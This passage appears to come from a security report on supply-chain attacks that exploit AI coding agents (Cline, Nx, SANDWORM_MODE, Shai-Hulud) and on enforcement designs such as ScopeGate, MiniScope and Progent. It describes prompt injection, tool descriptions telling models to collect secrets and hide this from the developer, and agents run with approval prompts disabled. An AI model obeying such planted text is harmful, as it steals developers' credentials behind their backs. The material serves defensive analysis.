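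Golan Myers, who found the flaw, compares this to "a lock that checks the address on the door" but not who owns the house. If a maintainer renamed, moved or deleted the repository, somebody else could register the old slug, add a workflow file with the right name and publish the package. According to Myers, quoted in The Hacker News' *GitHub Tightens npm Publishing After Flaw Left 1,500+ Packages Vulnerable to Hijacking* (2026), npm ignored the permanent number only until the first version was published from that repository, so the attack worked on packages whose maintainers had set up trusted publishing but never used it.

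Such unused settings may be fairly common, because since February 2026 maintainers have been able to configure many packages at once, a feature GitHub announced in *npm bulk trusted publishing config and script security now generally available* (2026). Bloom counted more than 1,500 exposed packages, which together had over a million downloads a month, or several hundred each on average. GitHub permanently retires the names of some popular repositories, but Myers told Zorz that Bloom had counted only names an attacker could claim. Bloom also carried out the whole attack on a package of its own. Myers did not know whether anyone had used it against someone else's package.

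Bloom reported the flaw on 6 June and GitHub confirmed it three days later. According to Bloom, GitHub stopped replying after 8 July, despite six further messages. On 2 October GitHub announced that a new trusted publishing configuration expires after 48 hours unless the maintainer uses it successfully. The first successful release ties the configuration to the repository's permanent identity. GitHub has not said whether it also tied configurations used before the change to their repositories' permanent identities.

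The flaw is a modern version of Hardy's problem with file names. npm treated a name as proof of permission, even though anyone could claim the name after its owner gave it up. The permanent number is better evidence because GitHub assigns it and signs the token that contains it.

### Signed provenance

A provenance attestation is a signed record of which repository and workflow built a package. npm creates one automatically for packages released through trusted publishing. Version 2.3.0 of Cline had none, which StepSecurity treated as a warning sign. A developer's machine could have refused the version for the same reason, but only if the developer expected Cline's releases to have an attestation. Likhith reports that earlier releases had one, while grith states that Cline was not yet using npm's provenance system. Cline's statement that versions from 2.4.0 "now include" attestations fits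 grith's account better.

Provenance does not show whether a project's maintainers wanted a release. The malicious TanStack packages had valid records that named the correct repository and workflow. The record in the SlugFest test was also valid, although it named the attacker's repository. *Attackers Abuse npm Trusted Publishing in GHAPPIER Campaign* (Mascellino, 2026) reports another compromised package with valid provenance in September.

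The difference between levels 2 and 3 of the SLSA standard explains the TanStack failure. npm's provenance meets level 2, which requires a hosted build service and an authenticated record. This is enough to expose an impostor who builds a package from another repository. Level 3 also requires the service to isolate builds from each other and from the key that signs the records. One build must not be able to put false entries in another's cache or affect the machine that the next build uses. SLSA argues that a service meeting these requirements would have prevented the TanStack attack. The cache rule would also have broken the link between Cline's triage workflow and its nightly release.

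Level 3 has limits too. On GitHub, developers currently reach it by calling a shared build workflow that somebody else maintains, so they have to trust whoever controls it. Even perfect isolation doesn't help if the source code is malicious.

SLSA suggests two further checks. The first is to watch for releases from failed builds. Both TanStack builds that published malicious packages failed because a test detected a problem after the packages were already out, so an alert could have shortened the exposure by hours. The second is for an independent party to rebuild packages from the public source code and compare the results with the published versions. This would have caught Cline 2.3.0, because the added script was not in Cline's repository.

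### Separate caches and package names

After the attack, Cline stopped using caches in any workflow with publishing credentials. If it had done so earlier, a stranger could still have made the triage agent run commands and perhaps stolen its key to Anthropic's service, but the altered files would not have reached the nightly release. The drawbacks are small, mostly slower builds, because the workflow has to download its packages again each time.

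In June 2026, GitHub made the shared cache read-only for workflows with untrusted triggers, which gives other projects similar protection without requiring their maintainers to understand the problem. InfoQ (2026) points out that many of GitHub's changes that year altered defaults rather than adding options. Since 2 December, GitHub has also blocked by default the trigger that let an outsider's code into TanStack's workflow. This change would not have affected Cline's triage agent, because that agent started when somebody opened an issue.

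If Cline had published its test versions under a separate package name and limited the nightly workflow's npm token to that package, an intruder who stole the token could have attacked the people who install test versions, but not Cline's ordinary users. The new option of several trusted publishing configurations for one package is weaker, because each configuration adds a way to publish and the package is only as safe as its least protected workflow. But a project can use it to restrict its nightly workflow to "staging", where a version waits until a maintainer approves it. Since September 2026, npm has also scanned staged versions for malware before anybody can approve them. The scan would probably not have flagged a script that only installed OpenClaw, but a maintainer might well have questioned an unexpected version.

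### Install scripts and release delays

Package managers can also protect the developer at the last step, by refusing to run install scripts or by waiting before they accept a new version. Stéphane Robert, using release dates from npm's registry, notes that npm was late to block install scripts. pnpm, a popular alternative, turned off dependencies' scripts in January 2025, eighteen months before npm did. Bun runs them only for packages on a list of trusted dependencies.

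These were the defaults in December 2026:

| Package manager | Does it run dependencies' install scripts? | Does it delay new versions? |
|---|---|---|
| npm 12 (July 2026) | Only for packages the developer has approved | No, but a setting is available |
| pnpm 11 (April 2026) | No | Yes, for 24 hours |
| Bun | Only for packages on its trusted list | Unconfirmed |
| Yarn | Unconfirmed for the newest release | Unconfirmed for the newest release |

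Yarn's older "Classic" line and its later releases use different settings, so a team that uses Yarn should check what its own version does.

The new npm default would probably have stopped the Cline release from installing OpenClaw. Developers normally install Cline's program globally, outside any project, so no project file can record an approval. GitHub refers developers to a separate setting for global installs. Without an approval there, npm 12 would have installed Cline but skipped the added script.

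npm 12 also refuses packages that come directly from a Git repository or a web address unless the developer allows them. This closes a less obvious gap, because GitHub had found that a package from a Git repository could run code during installation even with scripts turned off. The triage agent installed its package from a repository on GitHub, so the new default would have got in the way there as well. It would not have been much of an obstacle. The agent had a shell, and a stranger who could make it run an install command could have made it change the setting or run the code directly.

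Blocking install scripts doesn't stop malicious code in the package's main program. The intruder didn't change Cline's program file, but someone with the publish token could have added such code to it. The first time a developer started Cline, the code would have run with all of the developer's authority.

Approvals are another weak point. According to npm's documentation, the install command silently skips unapproved scripts. A package that needs its script may then fail later for no obvious reason, which could encourage people to use npm's command for approving everything at once. An agent with a terminal can run that command too. Bloom estimates that AI agents install about 70 packages a month on a typical company computer and nearly 350 on a developer's, not counting dependencies. Adebayo (2026), in *npm Trusted Publishing flaw left 1,500 packages open to attackers*, reports that Bloom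 stopped one customer's agent from installing a package affected by SlugFest. If agents do most of the installing, a prompt for human approval helps only when the agent cannot answer it itself.

A release delay is simpler and would have worked better against version 2.3.0, which was available for about eight hours. A machine with pnpm's 24-hour delay would never have installed it, so neither the install script nor the main program would have run.

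Automatic monitoring can catch a malicious release during the delay, without other people having to install it first and discover the problem. StepSecurity's monitoring flagged the Cline release after 14 minutes. Delays also hold back urgent security fixes, so npm added a warning for when this happens and a way to exempt chosen packages. An attacker could hide the malicious behaviour for longer than a day, but many attacks on npm packages depend on reaching a lot of machines before anyone notices, and a short delay makes that much harder.

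None of these settings apply to Cline's editor extension, which does not come through npm.

### Sandboxes for installs and local agents

An operating-system sandbox limits what a program can do even when it runs under the developer's account. It may be a container, a virtual machine or a set of rules that the operating system enforces on a process. A sandbox for installing packages might allow access to the project folder and the package registry, but not to the developer's home folder or keys. A hostile install script inside it has much less authority to abuse. This is the closest most developers can get to Hardy's remedy without changing operating systems.

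If a developer had installed Cline 2.3.0 in a disposable container, OpenClaw would have been installed there too and deleted with the container. Network restrictions alone would not have prevented the installation, because the script downloaded OpenClaw from the npm registry, which any sandbox for npm installs has to allow. They would be more useful against a script that tried to send stolen passwords to an attacker's server.

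The triage agent already ran in a sandbox, a temporary machine that GitHub discards after each job. But the job could write to a cache outside the machine, and another workflow trusted the cache's contents. Anyone who relies on a sandbox therefore needs to check what leaves it, including data written to caches or shared folders and files that a person will later open on the host computer.

grith proposes to check each operation as the program requests it from the operating system. It argues that such a product could have stopped the triage agent from installing a package from an unexpected repository, whatever the issue's title contained. This is plausible for the attack in January, because issue #8904 pointed to the attacker's own fork. It is less convincing for Khan's version, in which the address appeared to belong to Cline, so a rule that trusted Cline's repository would have allowed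 it. grith also suggests blocking connections to unknown servers. That might have stopped the attacker from collecting the tokens, but would not have prevented the job from writing to the cache, which is part of GitHub's own service.

Local coding agents are harder to confine than install scripts. An install script normally needs to do little more than compile some code, while an assistant like Cline needs to edit files, run commands and open web pages. Developers often want it to use their accounts as well. A commenter in the LWN discussion of grith's article thought few people wanted to restrict agents this way, because avoiding human supervision is much of their appeal. The commenter also argued that the danger comes from the software that turns a model's output into actions, and that this software would be just as dangerous if the model were replaced with a trivial program that repeated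 whatever a stranger typed.

A sensible compromise is to install packages in a stricter sandbox than the agent's own, and to give the agent credentials made for its task instead of the developer's. An agent that fixes bugs in one repository might get a token that can propose changes to that repository and expires the same day. If a malicious package or a stranger's text takes control of the agent, the attacker gets that token and not the developer's cloud account. The attacker could still do anything the token allows, such as propose a change with a hidden flaw, because a sandbox has no way to check whether the developer wanted that change.

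## Malicious packages that give orders to agents already installed

The altered Cline release installed its own agent. Many developers already have an agent that they chose and configured, and a malicious package can use that one instead. Since August 2025, attackers have done this by running the agent with their own prompt, adding a tool to it, and changing the files it loads at startup. In each of these attacks, the package already had the developer's authority, so it isn't obvious what the attacker gains by using an agent with the same authority.

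### Nx: running the assistant directly

Nx is a tool for building JavaScript projects, with more than four million downloads a week. On 26 August 2025, an attacker began publishing malicious versions of it on npm. *s1ngularity* (Kurmi, 2025) reports that the attacker stole the publish token through a GitHub workflow that pasted the title of each pull request into a shell command, so anyone could run a command by putting it in a title. The maintainers had removed this workflow from the main branch, but the attacker probably used an older branch that still had it. This resembles the attack on Cline, although no language model was involved at this stage.

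The malicious versions contained a lifecycle script that ran on macOS and Linux. Gooding, Brown and van der Zee (2025), in *Nx npm Packages Compromised in Supply Chain Attack Weaponizing AI CLI Tools*, describe how the script used AI:

1. It looked for three assistants that run in a terminal: Claude, Google's Gemini and Amazon Q.
2. It started them with their approval prompts switched off and told them to list files that might contain secrets.
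3. It read the files on the list itself.
4. It created a public repository in the victim's own GitHub account and uploaded the contents there.

The script also used ordinary code to take GitHub tokens, npm tokens and all the environment variables. Some victims never installed the malicious version themselves. Their editor extension for Nx downloaded the newest release just to check its version number.

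An approval prompt can protect a developer from an agent's mistakes, but not from another program running under the same account. Whoever starts the agent can turn the prompt off, and the agent cannot distinguish the developer from a script running under the developer's account.

npm removed the main malicious versions after about four hours. The security company GitGuardian (2025) found 2,349 different secrets in 1,079 of the public repositories, and about half of the secrets still worked. Its count covers secrets leaked up to the afternoon of 27 August. The later analysis in Wiz's *s1ngularity's Aftermath* puts the number of users with leaked secrets at more than 1,700. Neither figure includes people whose machines had no GitHub login, because the script then had nowhere to upload the data.

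On 28 August, attackers began using the stolen GitHub tokens to make private repositories public. Wiz counted more than 6,700 of these from at least 480 accounts, and GitGuardian counted 10,767.

The assistants were not very useful to the attacker. GitGuardian found that the script had targeted assistants on 366 systems, but only 95 of them had the requested list of files. The company thinks many assistants refused, and some said that they would not help collect credentials. But not all of the other 271 cases were refusals. Wiz found that Claude refused in almost a quarter of its runs and Gemini less often. Many of the other failures had ordinary causes. Some users had run out of credit or had not logged in, and on some machines Claude would not skip its approval prompts until a person had accepted that mode. Gemini's default restriction to the project folder stopped almost a quarter of its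 runs. Many searches covered only the folder that contained Nx and returned 14 or 15 harmless files.

The attacker rewrote the prompt at least twice during the attack. One version presented the search as an authorised security test, which seems to have made refusals more common.

Overall, the assistants' searches produced stolen data in under a quarter of cases. Wiz found fewer than 100 valid secrets among the 20,000 files the assistants helped steal, while the whole attack exposed more than 2,000, so ordinary code did nearly all the damage. The models were from 2025. A current model would probably search better, but it might also refuse more often.

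Kurmi wrote that the malware used the assistants "to bypass traditional security boundaries", but it is hard to see which ones, since the script could already open every file that an assistant could list for it. For the same reason, the attack does not meet the first condition in *Proof-of-Continuity*'s definition of a confused deputy, that the requester lack the permission. It does fit Karp's looser definition, because the assistants used their permissions on files that somebody else had chosen. Wiz gives a more convincing reason for using AI, which is that a search described in plain language is flexible and may escape software that looks for familiar malicious code. Such a search can also fail in many more ways.

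### SANDWORM_MODE: adding a tool

Coding assistants often connect to other software through the Model Context Protocol (MCP), a common standard for giving models access to tools. A configuration file lists the assistant's tool servers. Each server supplies descriptions of its tools, which the model reads to decide when and how to call them. Anyone who can edit the configuration file can therefore add a server whose tool descriptions contain text they want the model to read.

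In February 2026, the security company Socket reported a group of malicious npm packages that gave orders to AI agents already installed. The campaign is known as SANDWORM_MODE, after a name in its code. CrowdStrike's *Denying the Worm* (2026) counts 19 packages under two publisher names. The package names were misspellings of popular ones, including Claude Code and a small library for coloured text. The malicious code ran when a program loaded the package, so blocking install scripts would not have stopped it.

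*SANDWORM_MODE* (Raj, 2026) analyzes the code, which immediately stole npm tokens, GitHub tokens and other secrets. On a developer's machine it then waited (48 to 96 hours, according to CrowdStrike) before continuing, while on a build server it continued at once. Scanners usually watch a program for only a minute or two, so the delay made them less likely to see what the code did next.

After the delay, the code wrote an MCP server to a hidden folder and added it to the configuration of any assistants it found, including Claude Code, Cursor and Windsurf. Every tool description ended with text instructing the model to read the developer's server login keys, cloud credentials and other secrets, pass them to the tool as an argument, and not mention this to the developer.

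This attack resembles Hardy's compiler much more than the Nx attack does. The assistant opens the developer's key files because a tool's author named them. The only check is whether the server appears in the configuration file, and the server passes even if malware added the entry. The entry stays there after the developer removes the package, so the assistant may read credentials created after the infection.

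But the attack seems unfinished. Raj found that the rogue server only saved the credentials to a file on the same machine. It had no code for sending them over the network, and nothing else in the malware collected the file. CrowdStrike says the server gave assistants instructions to "exfiltrate" the secrets, which makes this part of the attack sound more complete than it was. Raj suggests that the attacker may have planned to collect the file later or add the missing code in another version. It's also impossible to tell from the code how often an assistant would have obeyed the instructions.

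Even if the assistant had followed the malware's orders, it would have given the attacker little new authority, because the malware could read the same files itself. Using the assistant could still have made the attack harder to detect. Security software may notice when an unknown script reads a login key, but developers expect a coding assistant to read files, start programs and use the network.

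CrowdStrike tried to build alerts for the campaign and investigated 14 of the malware's behaviours. Only nine produced a usable signal, and only two were reliable enough for alerts that customers would see. For the rest, legitimate developer tools left records much like the malware's. CrowdStrike sells this kind of detection and had an incentive to report a better result, so its figures are fairly persuasive. However, they cover the whole campaign, including behaviours that needed no AI assistant, and some of those, such as publishing altered packages, were among the hardest to detect.

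### Shai-Hulud: changing the start-up files

Shai-Hulud is a family of npm worms that first appeared in September 2025. These worms steal a developer's publish token and add themselves to every package the developer can publish. When other developers install those packages, the process repeats. SC Media reports that Socket could not determine whether the people behind Shai-Hulud also made SANDWORM_MODE or someone else imitated them.

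On 29 April 2026, a version called Mini Shai-Hulud appeared in four packages for developers who use SAP's business software. As well as stealing credentials, it planted start-up commands in its victims' repositories. It used features of two common programs:

- VS Code, a widely used editor, can run a task when somebody opens a project folder.
- Claude Code can run a command, called a hook, at the start of each session.

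Both programs read these commands from files in the project. The worm added a command for each program and saved its changes to as many as fifty branches of every repository it could reach. OpenSourceMalware's *Mini Shai-Hulud Weaponizes Tasks.JSON Files* notes that a North Korean campaign had been using the VS Code method since late 2025, while the Claude Code hook was new. The April packages had already used agent sessions to persist, although Sonar's *Mini Shai-Hulud targets AI coding agents* describes the wave of 19 May as the first supply chain attack designed to do so.

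The hook runs every time Claude Code opens, before the user does anything (Hive Security, 2026). The software around the language model carries out the command without involving the model, so the attacker doesn't need prompt injection, and a model that reliably refused malicious requests would not prevent the attack.

Unlike the other two methods, this one can give the attacker authority that the original malware did not have. If the person who installs the package can write to a shared repository, a planted command can also run on the machines of colleagues who open the project, with those colleagues' credentials, even if they never install the package. An editor task can do the same without AI, but the Claude Code hook also reaches people who work mainly through an agent.

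Removing the malicious package does not remove the planted files. Cleaning the main branch may not be enough either, because the worm also changes the other branches.

The worms also disguised themselves with the names of AI tools. Unit 42, the threat research team of Palo Alto Networks, found that the April worm made its changes under the name "claude", with a message about updating dependencies. In August, a later version added a workflow that collected a repository's secrets and was named "Run Copilot", after GitHub's coding assistant. Developers who are used to routine changes from agents could easily overlook both.

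### How far the worms spread

Mini Shai-Hulud's later waves used the same planted files, and in June a variant called Miasma added more. SafeDep's *Config Files That Run Code* lists seven configuration files that started the same malicious program, for Claude Code, Gemini, Cursor, VS Code and three package managers.

The largest wave began on 4 August with keyv, a data storage library that had over 600 million downloads in the previous month. Counts of the affected packages vary widely. Elastic Security Labs' *Shai-Hulud strikes again* (2026) gave an early count of more than 400. GitGuardian (2026) gives a reported total of more than 800, and *Shai-Hulud's New Frontier* (Yassin and Rapoport, 2026) gives the same figure. TechRadar's *New ChainDrop worm poisons over 1,300 npm packages* takes its number from the security company Aikido.

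Sonatype's *Mini Shai-Hulud npm Attack* (2026) counted 2,225 versions rather than packages. The worm published about two versions of each package in the two large May waves. At that rate, 2,225 versions would mean roughly 1,000 to 1,100 packages. This rough estimate suggests that "more than 800" is a reasonable minimum and that the total may have been well above it.

| Start of wave (2026) | Where it started | Packages | Malicious versions | Source of the count |
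|---|---|---|---|---|
| 29 April | SAP developer tools | 4 | 4 | Unit 42 |
| 11 May | TanStack | 169 on npm | 373 | Unit 42 |
| 19 May | AntV chart libraries | 323 | 639 | Unit 42 |
| 1 June | Red Hat | At least 32 | – | Unit 42 |
| 3 June | Several publishers | 57 | More than 286 | Hive Security |
| 4 August | keyv | More than 800 | 2,225 | GitGuardian for packages, Sonatype for versions |

The figures for 11 May are easier to reconcile, because Expel's *Mini Shai Hulud* includes packages on PyPI, the main Python registry, in its total of more than 170.

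The number of packages is a poor guide to the number of victims. The April wave started with four packages, but OpenSourceMalware reports that it spread to more than 1,000 repositories. The table may also include attacks by several groups, because somebody published the worm's source code on 12 May and anyone could then adapt it.

### Campaigns since August

In September, Aikido found an older Shai-Hulud program in four new npm releases. *Is Shai-Hulud back?* (Woollacott, 2026) reports that npm's malware scanning had missed them. On 8 October, a worm of the same family appeared in a package from Tensorlake. *Shai-Hulud Worm Steals AI Credentials via Tensorlake npm* (Cross, 2026) reports that the worm targeted Claude's configuration files and cloud credentials.

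At the end of October, dasTECHNO's *npm-Wurm testmetest* (2026) reported that a smaller worm, testmetest, had taken over 42 GitHub repositories belonging to 11 owners. It launched through Claude Code, Gemini, Cursor or VS Code, so attackers were still using the method six months after the first Mini Shai-Hulud wave.

The Hacker News' *Fake Web3 Accelerator Uses npm Packages to Spread Malware* (2026) describes another October campaign, in which npm packages installed password-stealing programs on Windows and a backdoor on macOS. The packages also redirected AI agents' requests to services run by the attackers. Through these services, the attackers can probably read the code and documents that an agent sends to its model. They might also be able to answer in the model's place and choose the agent's next tool call. This would be more powerful than prompt injection, because the attackers wouldn't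 have to get a model to follow malicious instructions.

An attacker may not need to put any code on the machine first. *A backdoored extension and malicious instruction files in AI coding tools* (2026) summarises a case described by the security company Forever Security, in which a text file found in a Downloads folder contained instructions for Codex, OpenAI's coding agent, to install a malicious package. The file contained no program for a malware scanner to recognise. If Codex had followed the instructions, it would have both decided to install the package and provided the authority to do so. This is a true confused deputy case, because the file's author had no access to the machine. Tests by Isbarov and colleagues suggest that such instruction files can work.

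On 29 October, a tampered version of the Claude Code extension was available for about 11 hours in the marketplace of Cursor, an AI code editor. Cursor then removed it, as Socket's *Cursor Removes Malicious Claude Code 2.1.313 Extension From Its Marketplace* (2026) reports. An Anthropic employee said the company's official channels were not affected. The attacker had altered the extension that developers installed as Claude Code, so the attack didn't need to trick or reconfigure a genuine agent.

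### Trust prompts and other responses

npm reacted quickly to the Nx attack. By the afternoon of 27 August, it had made two-factor authentication mandatory for Nx's maintainers, stopped them from publishing with tokens and moved all the Nx packages to trusted publishing. These measures protect Nx's releases but do not change what a malicious package can do with an assistant.

npm made a broader change on 8 July 2026, when it began blocking install scripts by default. Yassin and Rapoport present the August wave, less than a month later, as evidence that attackers had moved from package installation to editors and agents. This is only partly right, because the worm had been planting files aimed at editors and agents since April, before npm's change, and the August packages still relied on an install script. That reliance is why Elastic Security Labs recommends upgrading to npm 12. Yassin and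 Rapoport are right, though, that upgrading does nothing about commands already planted in repositories.

For these files, the most direct protection is a trust prompt, which asks the developer to approve a project before the editor or agent runs anything from it. VS Code, for example, runs automatic tasks only in folders the user has trusted, and a separate setting can restrict them further. This should help a developer who downloads a stranger's project and is careful about what to trust.

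The folder-trust prompt helps much less with Shai-Hulud, because the worm changes repositories that its victims and their colleagues already use. They have probably trusted those folders, and that approval covers files that may change every day, so a new command can run silently after the next update. npm made a similar mistake with repository names in the SlugFest case. A better prompt would show the command and appear again whenever the command changed.

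Even this would not stop malware that already runs on the developer's account. The Nx script turned off approval prompts when it started the assistants, and SANDWORM_MODE edited their configuration directly. If the assistant keeps its record of approved commands in a file that the developer can edit, the malware can probably edit it too. An organisation could store the list of permitted commands where only an administrator can change it. OpenSourceMalware recommends an allowlist for start-up commands but does not discuss where to store it.

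Projects can also require a second person to review changes to agent and editor settings, as OpenSourceMalware, like Yassin and Rapoport, advises. The requirement would need to cover every branch, since the worm is not limited to the main one. Review would make it harder for an attacker with one stolen account to reach everyone else on the project.

Revoking stolen credentials is usually the first step after a theft, but it can trigger further damage. The worm of 11 May checked every minute whether its stolen GitHub token still worked, and deleted the user's home folder if it didn't. Cross reports the same behaviour in the Tensorlake worm. Sonatype therefore advises people to remove the malware and any planted files before they revoke anything. The attacker has working credentials for longer as a result, so the clean-up has to be fast. An agent's settings are now one of the places to check.

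## Checking each action an agent takes, not only which tools it has

An agent's settings usually list the tools it may use. Cline's settings let its triage agent use a shell, but nothing checked which commands the agent ran. In a stricter design, every tool call must pass through an enforcement point, which is software outside the model that checks the call, including its values, and allows or refuses it. The checks needed depend on whose authority the agent is misusing.

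### The user's rights and the stranger's text

*A Framework for Formalizing LLM Agent Security* gives a formal condition for the salary example, in which an employee asks an agent what everyone earns. Let R be the permission relation, a set of pairs in which (s, t) means that s may access t. The agent is a confused deputy when it accesses the resource for the user and

(user, resource) ∉ R, but (agent, resource) ∈ R.

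Software can stop an agent from exceeding the user's rights by checking those rights before each call, or by making the call with the user's credential instead of the agent's. AWS, Amazon's cloud division, lists failing to do this as a common mistake in its guidance on agents. If a call does not include the user's identity, the service receiving it cannot apply the user's limits, and the call runs with the agent's permissions.

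The same check does not stop a third party from using the authority of a user who has permission, because (user, resource) ∈ R and the check passes. *AI agent security* (Constantin, 2026) describes an example from July, when Manifold Security showed that any other browser extension could hijack Claude for Chrome, Anthropic's browser assistant. The assistant started certain built-in tasks when it detected a click, without checking that the user had made it. Another extension could fake a click and have the assistant read the user's Gmail, and the check would pass because the user is allowed to read that mail.

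The framework treats this as a separate violation, in which an agent follows instructions from an unauthenticated source. In its example, a user asks a cooking assistant to order ingredients, but text on the recipe page names a payment card, and the assistant pays with it. The user is allowed to use that card and did want the ingredients, but only the user should have chosen how to pay.

The framework's own formal definition would allow this attack. It accepts an instruction from an unauthenticated source whenever the resulting action serves the user's goal, and paying for the ingredients does. This exception is meant for harmless directions, such as an oven temperature. One fix is to judge the values in a call separately from the action, since the user chose to buy something but the choice of card came from the web page.

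### Exposing a tool and authorising a call

Mellafe Zuvic (2026), in *Capability Gates Are Not Authorization*, bases a design on the distinction between checking which tools an agent has and checking each action it takes. Suppose a merchant's agent reads email and has a tool that changes the account receiving the merchant's payouts. A stranger's email leads the model to call the tool with the stranger's account number. The software around the model checks that the tool exists and that the account number has the right format. Both checks pass, but neither compares the number with the accounts the merchant has verified.

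Exposing a tool determines which kinds of action the model can request, while authorising each call determines whether a specific request, with its account number and merchant, may go ahead. Mellafe Zuvic calls the choice of which tools to expose "capability gating", which is confusing because "capability" has an older meaning. Hardy's remedy used capabilities in that older sense, and would have given the agent a reference to one verified account and no way to name any other.

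In June 2026 Mellafe Zuvic examined the public source code of three toolkits for building agents, to see what happens between the model's request and its execution:

- LangChain and its companion LangGraph look up the tool by name, usually check the format of the values, and run it. Developers can attach functions that observe the call, but these cannot veto it. An approval step is available, though not by default.
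- LlamaIndex checks that the tool exists and passes it whatever values the model supplied. If the tool does not exist, LlamaIndex tells the model so and does not treat the request as a security event.
- The Stripe Agent Toolkit, which works with payments, lets developers restrict the kinds of action and the reach of the access key. Within those limits it forwards the model's choice of amount, customer and other details.

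None of the three had a default check that refuses a call unless a rule approves its values. Mellafe Zuvic sent the payout request through LangChain's normal path to a simulated merchant, and the account changed. The same happened with LlamaIndex. A fixed request stood in for a compromised model's output, and the audit did not cover any checks Stripe runs on its own servers.

Mellafe Zuvic does not call these gaps vulnerabilities, since the toolkits leave the check to the developers who use them. Leaving it to them makes sense because LangChain's makers cannot know which accounts a merchant has verified. But a toolkit could block any tool that moves money until the developer either supplies a rule or explicitly declines to.

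The missing check matters because models do make such requests. In a companion test of 27 models, Mellafe Zuvic planted instructions that presented an unauthorised action as a necessary part of the user's task. The twelve cheaper models attempted the action at a mean rate of 60.3%, and the fifteen flagship models at 18.9%. The test software prevented these attempts from having any real effect.

Results varied widely around the averages. GPT-4o mini and GLM-4.5-Air made the attempt every time, while Gemini 3.1 Pro never did, though some other flagships had high rates. The wording of the attack also had a large effect, with GLM-4.7's rate rising from 28% for a crude demand to 100% for one that seemed to fit the task. One researcher wrote all the scenarios for the wording comparison, and each was a single exchange, so the exact rates deserve less weight than the pattern.

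Newer flagship models may do better, as Claude Opus 4.7 and GPT-5.4 did in the *GitInject* tests. But a company that handles thousands of routine requests has a reason to choose a cheaper model, and an attacker can try more than once.

### ScopeGate's decision procedure

ScopeGate, Mellafe Zuvic's own enforcement point, sits between the model and its tools and uses no language model. It receives the proposed call, some trusted context and a policy, then goes through five stages:

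1. **Scope.** If the policy does not list the tool, ScopeGate refuses the call.
2. **Authorisation.** If the policy lists permitted values for an argument, the value must be on the list. The stranger's account fails here.
3. **Money.** For payments and refunds, the amount must be a finite number between zero and the tool's ceiling.
4. **Idempotency.** Where the policy requires it, the trusted context must contain a key that identifies the operation, which makes it harder to repeat a payment by sending the same request again.
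5. **Default deny.** ScopeGate allows only calls that pass every stage, and treats any error as a refusal.

Mellafe Zuvic tried 48 prepared ways around these checks, including invisible characters, lookalike letters and values of the wrong type. None worked on the final version. An earlier prototype allowed a payment whose amount was NaN ("not a number"). It blocked only amounts above the ceiling, and any comparison with NaN is false. The final version requires the amount to be within the range, so it rejects NaN.

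In an adaptive test, a GLM-5.2 model attacked ScopeGate for 40 rounds and received the reason for each refusal. All 29 of its unauthorised attempts failed. Nine other rounds produced malformed requests, and two produced harmless calls that ScopeGate allowed. In a simulated payment agent, GLM-4.5-Air and GPT-4o mini both attempted the unauthorised payout in all ten trials, and ScopeGate blocked it every time. In a separate check, ScopeGate allowed all ten legitimate calls.

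These zeros are not very surprising, because ScopeGate compares an account number with a list, and no wording in an email can change the result. The tests are mostly useful for finding programming errors such as the NaN bug. They cannot show whether a business would write the right list, and ten legitimate calls are too few to estimate how often the list would block real work.

Even a correct list can permit actions the user didn't ask for, because the policy stays the same whatever the request. Suppose the agent from the first section, which was asked only to summarise invoices, normally pays verified suppliers. A stranger's email could still make it pay one of them an amount below the ceiling.

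### MiniScope and Progent

Two other designs fit the agent's permissions to the task. *MiniScope* (Zhu, Tseng and colleagues, 2025) starts from OAuth, the system behind the screens that ask people to let an app access their account. Services that use OAuth divide permissions into scopes, each covering a set of operations.

The agent begins with no permissions and submits a plan of the calls it wants to make. MiniScope then looks for the cheapest set of scopes that covers the plan. Let xᵥ be 1 if it selects scope v and 0 if it does not. It solves

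minimise Σ cost(v) · xᵥ,

subject to the condition that at least one selected scope permits each planned call. The cost depends on how many operations a scope allows. Simply taking the narrowest scope for each call would not always work, because scopes overlap. In Google Calendar, 24 of the 37 operations are available by more than one route.

When an agent needs a permission scope it lacks, MiniScope asks the user to grant it once, for the session, or permanently. MiniScope keeps the user's credentials and gives the agent only a session token, so the agent has to send every call through MiniScope. In one example, a user asks the agent to reply to an email that contains an instruction to delete it afterwards. The agent's new plan needs full access to the mailbox, so MiniScope asks the user for permission, which gives the user a chance to notice and refuse.

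The calculation added 1–6% to the time a task took. It was also more reliable than asking a language model to choose the scopes. Commercial models found the best answer in 70–83% of cases, and open models did in 20–34%. Zhu and colleagues applied the same method to the connectors that link ChatGPT and Claude to other services, and found six with broader permissions than their listed functions required. ChatGPT's Gmail connector requested access to 50 operations but needed only 32.

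However, a task may have more than one least-privilege scope. *Incomparable Minima in Agent Tool Authorization* (2026) notes that MiniScope does not discuss whether its solution is unique. Two scopes may each be sufficient without either containing the other, and the choice then depends on the formula used to compare them. A formula that counts operations could select a scope with one dangerous operation over a scope with five harmless ones.

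MiniScope's more serious limitation is that it does not check the values in a call. Once a user has let the agent send email, a stranger's text can change the recipient and MiniScope will still allow the call. It also would not protect the payout account if the user had granted the scope for changing it.

Shi, He and colleagues (2025), in *Progent*, do check values, using rules that can change during the task. In their example, a user asks an agent to carry out the to-do list in an email from Alice:

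1. A language model reads the user's request and drafts a policy that allows only a search for that email.
2. The list asks for a summary of recent emails, posted to the user's Slack account. The model proposes a policy that also allows reading email and posting to Slack.
3. The agent looks up the Slack account, and the model narrows the rule so that messages can go only there.
4. One of the recent emails contains an instruction to forward the inbox to a stranger. If this fools the model, it proposes a policy that allows sending email.

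Progent applies an update automatically if the new policy allows no tool calls that the old one did not, as in step 3. Otherwise the update needs approval, as in steps 2 and 4. To check this, Progent uses a solver, a program that settles logical questions by calculation. If A(P) is the set of all tool calls that policy P allows, the solver checks whether A(P′) ⊆ A(P), where P is the old policy and P′ is the new one. The attacker may fool the model that drafts the policy, but the solver will still detect that the new policy is wider.

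On AgentDojo, a standard set of simulated office and banking tasks, Progent reduced successful attacks from 39.9% to 1.0%. On another benchmark, ASB, the rate fell from 70.3% to 3.9%. However, Progent automatically approved every wider policy in these runs, to imitate a careless user, so the solver's check stopped nothing. The improvement came from the rules the model drafted. The initial policy, without updates, reduced the AgentDojo rate to 2.5%.

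With a human reviewer the rate fell to zero, but Shi and colleagues assumed the reviewer would reject any malicious address. Only 6% of the updates needed approval. The main tests used GPT-4o, now an old model. Claude Sonnet 4 was much more resistant even without Progent, which reduced its rate from 6.8% to 0.5%.

| | ScopeGate | MiniScope | Progent |
|---|---|---|---|
| What does it check? | The tool and selected values | Whether a granted scope covers the operation | The tool and its values |
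| Who sets the limits? | The operator | The user, who grants scopes that a solver has selected | A model drafts them, and a person or preset rule decides whether to widen them |
| Do they change with the task? | No | Yes | Yes |
| What could the check not detect? | A permitted payment that nobody asked for | A wrong recipient or amount within a granted scope | Misuse that stays within the task's rules |

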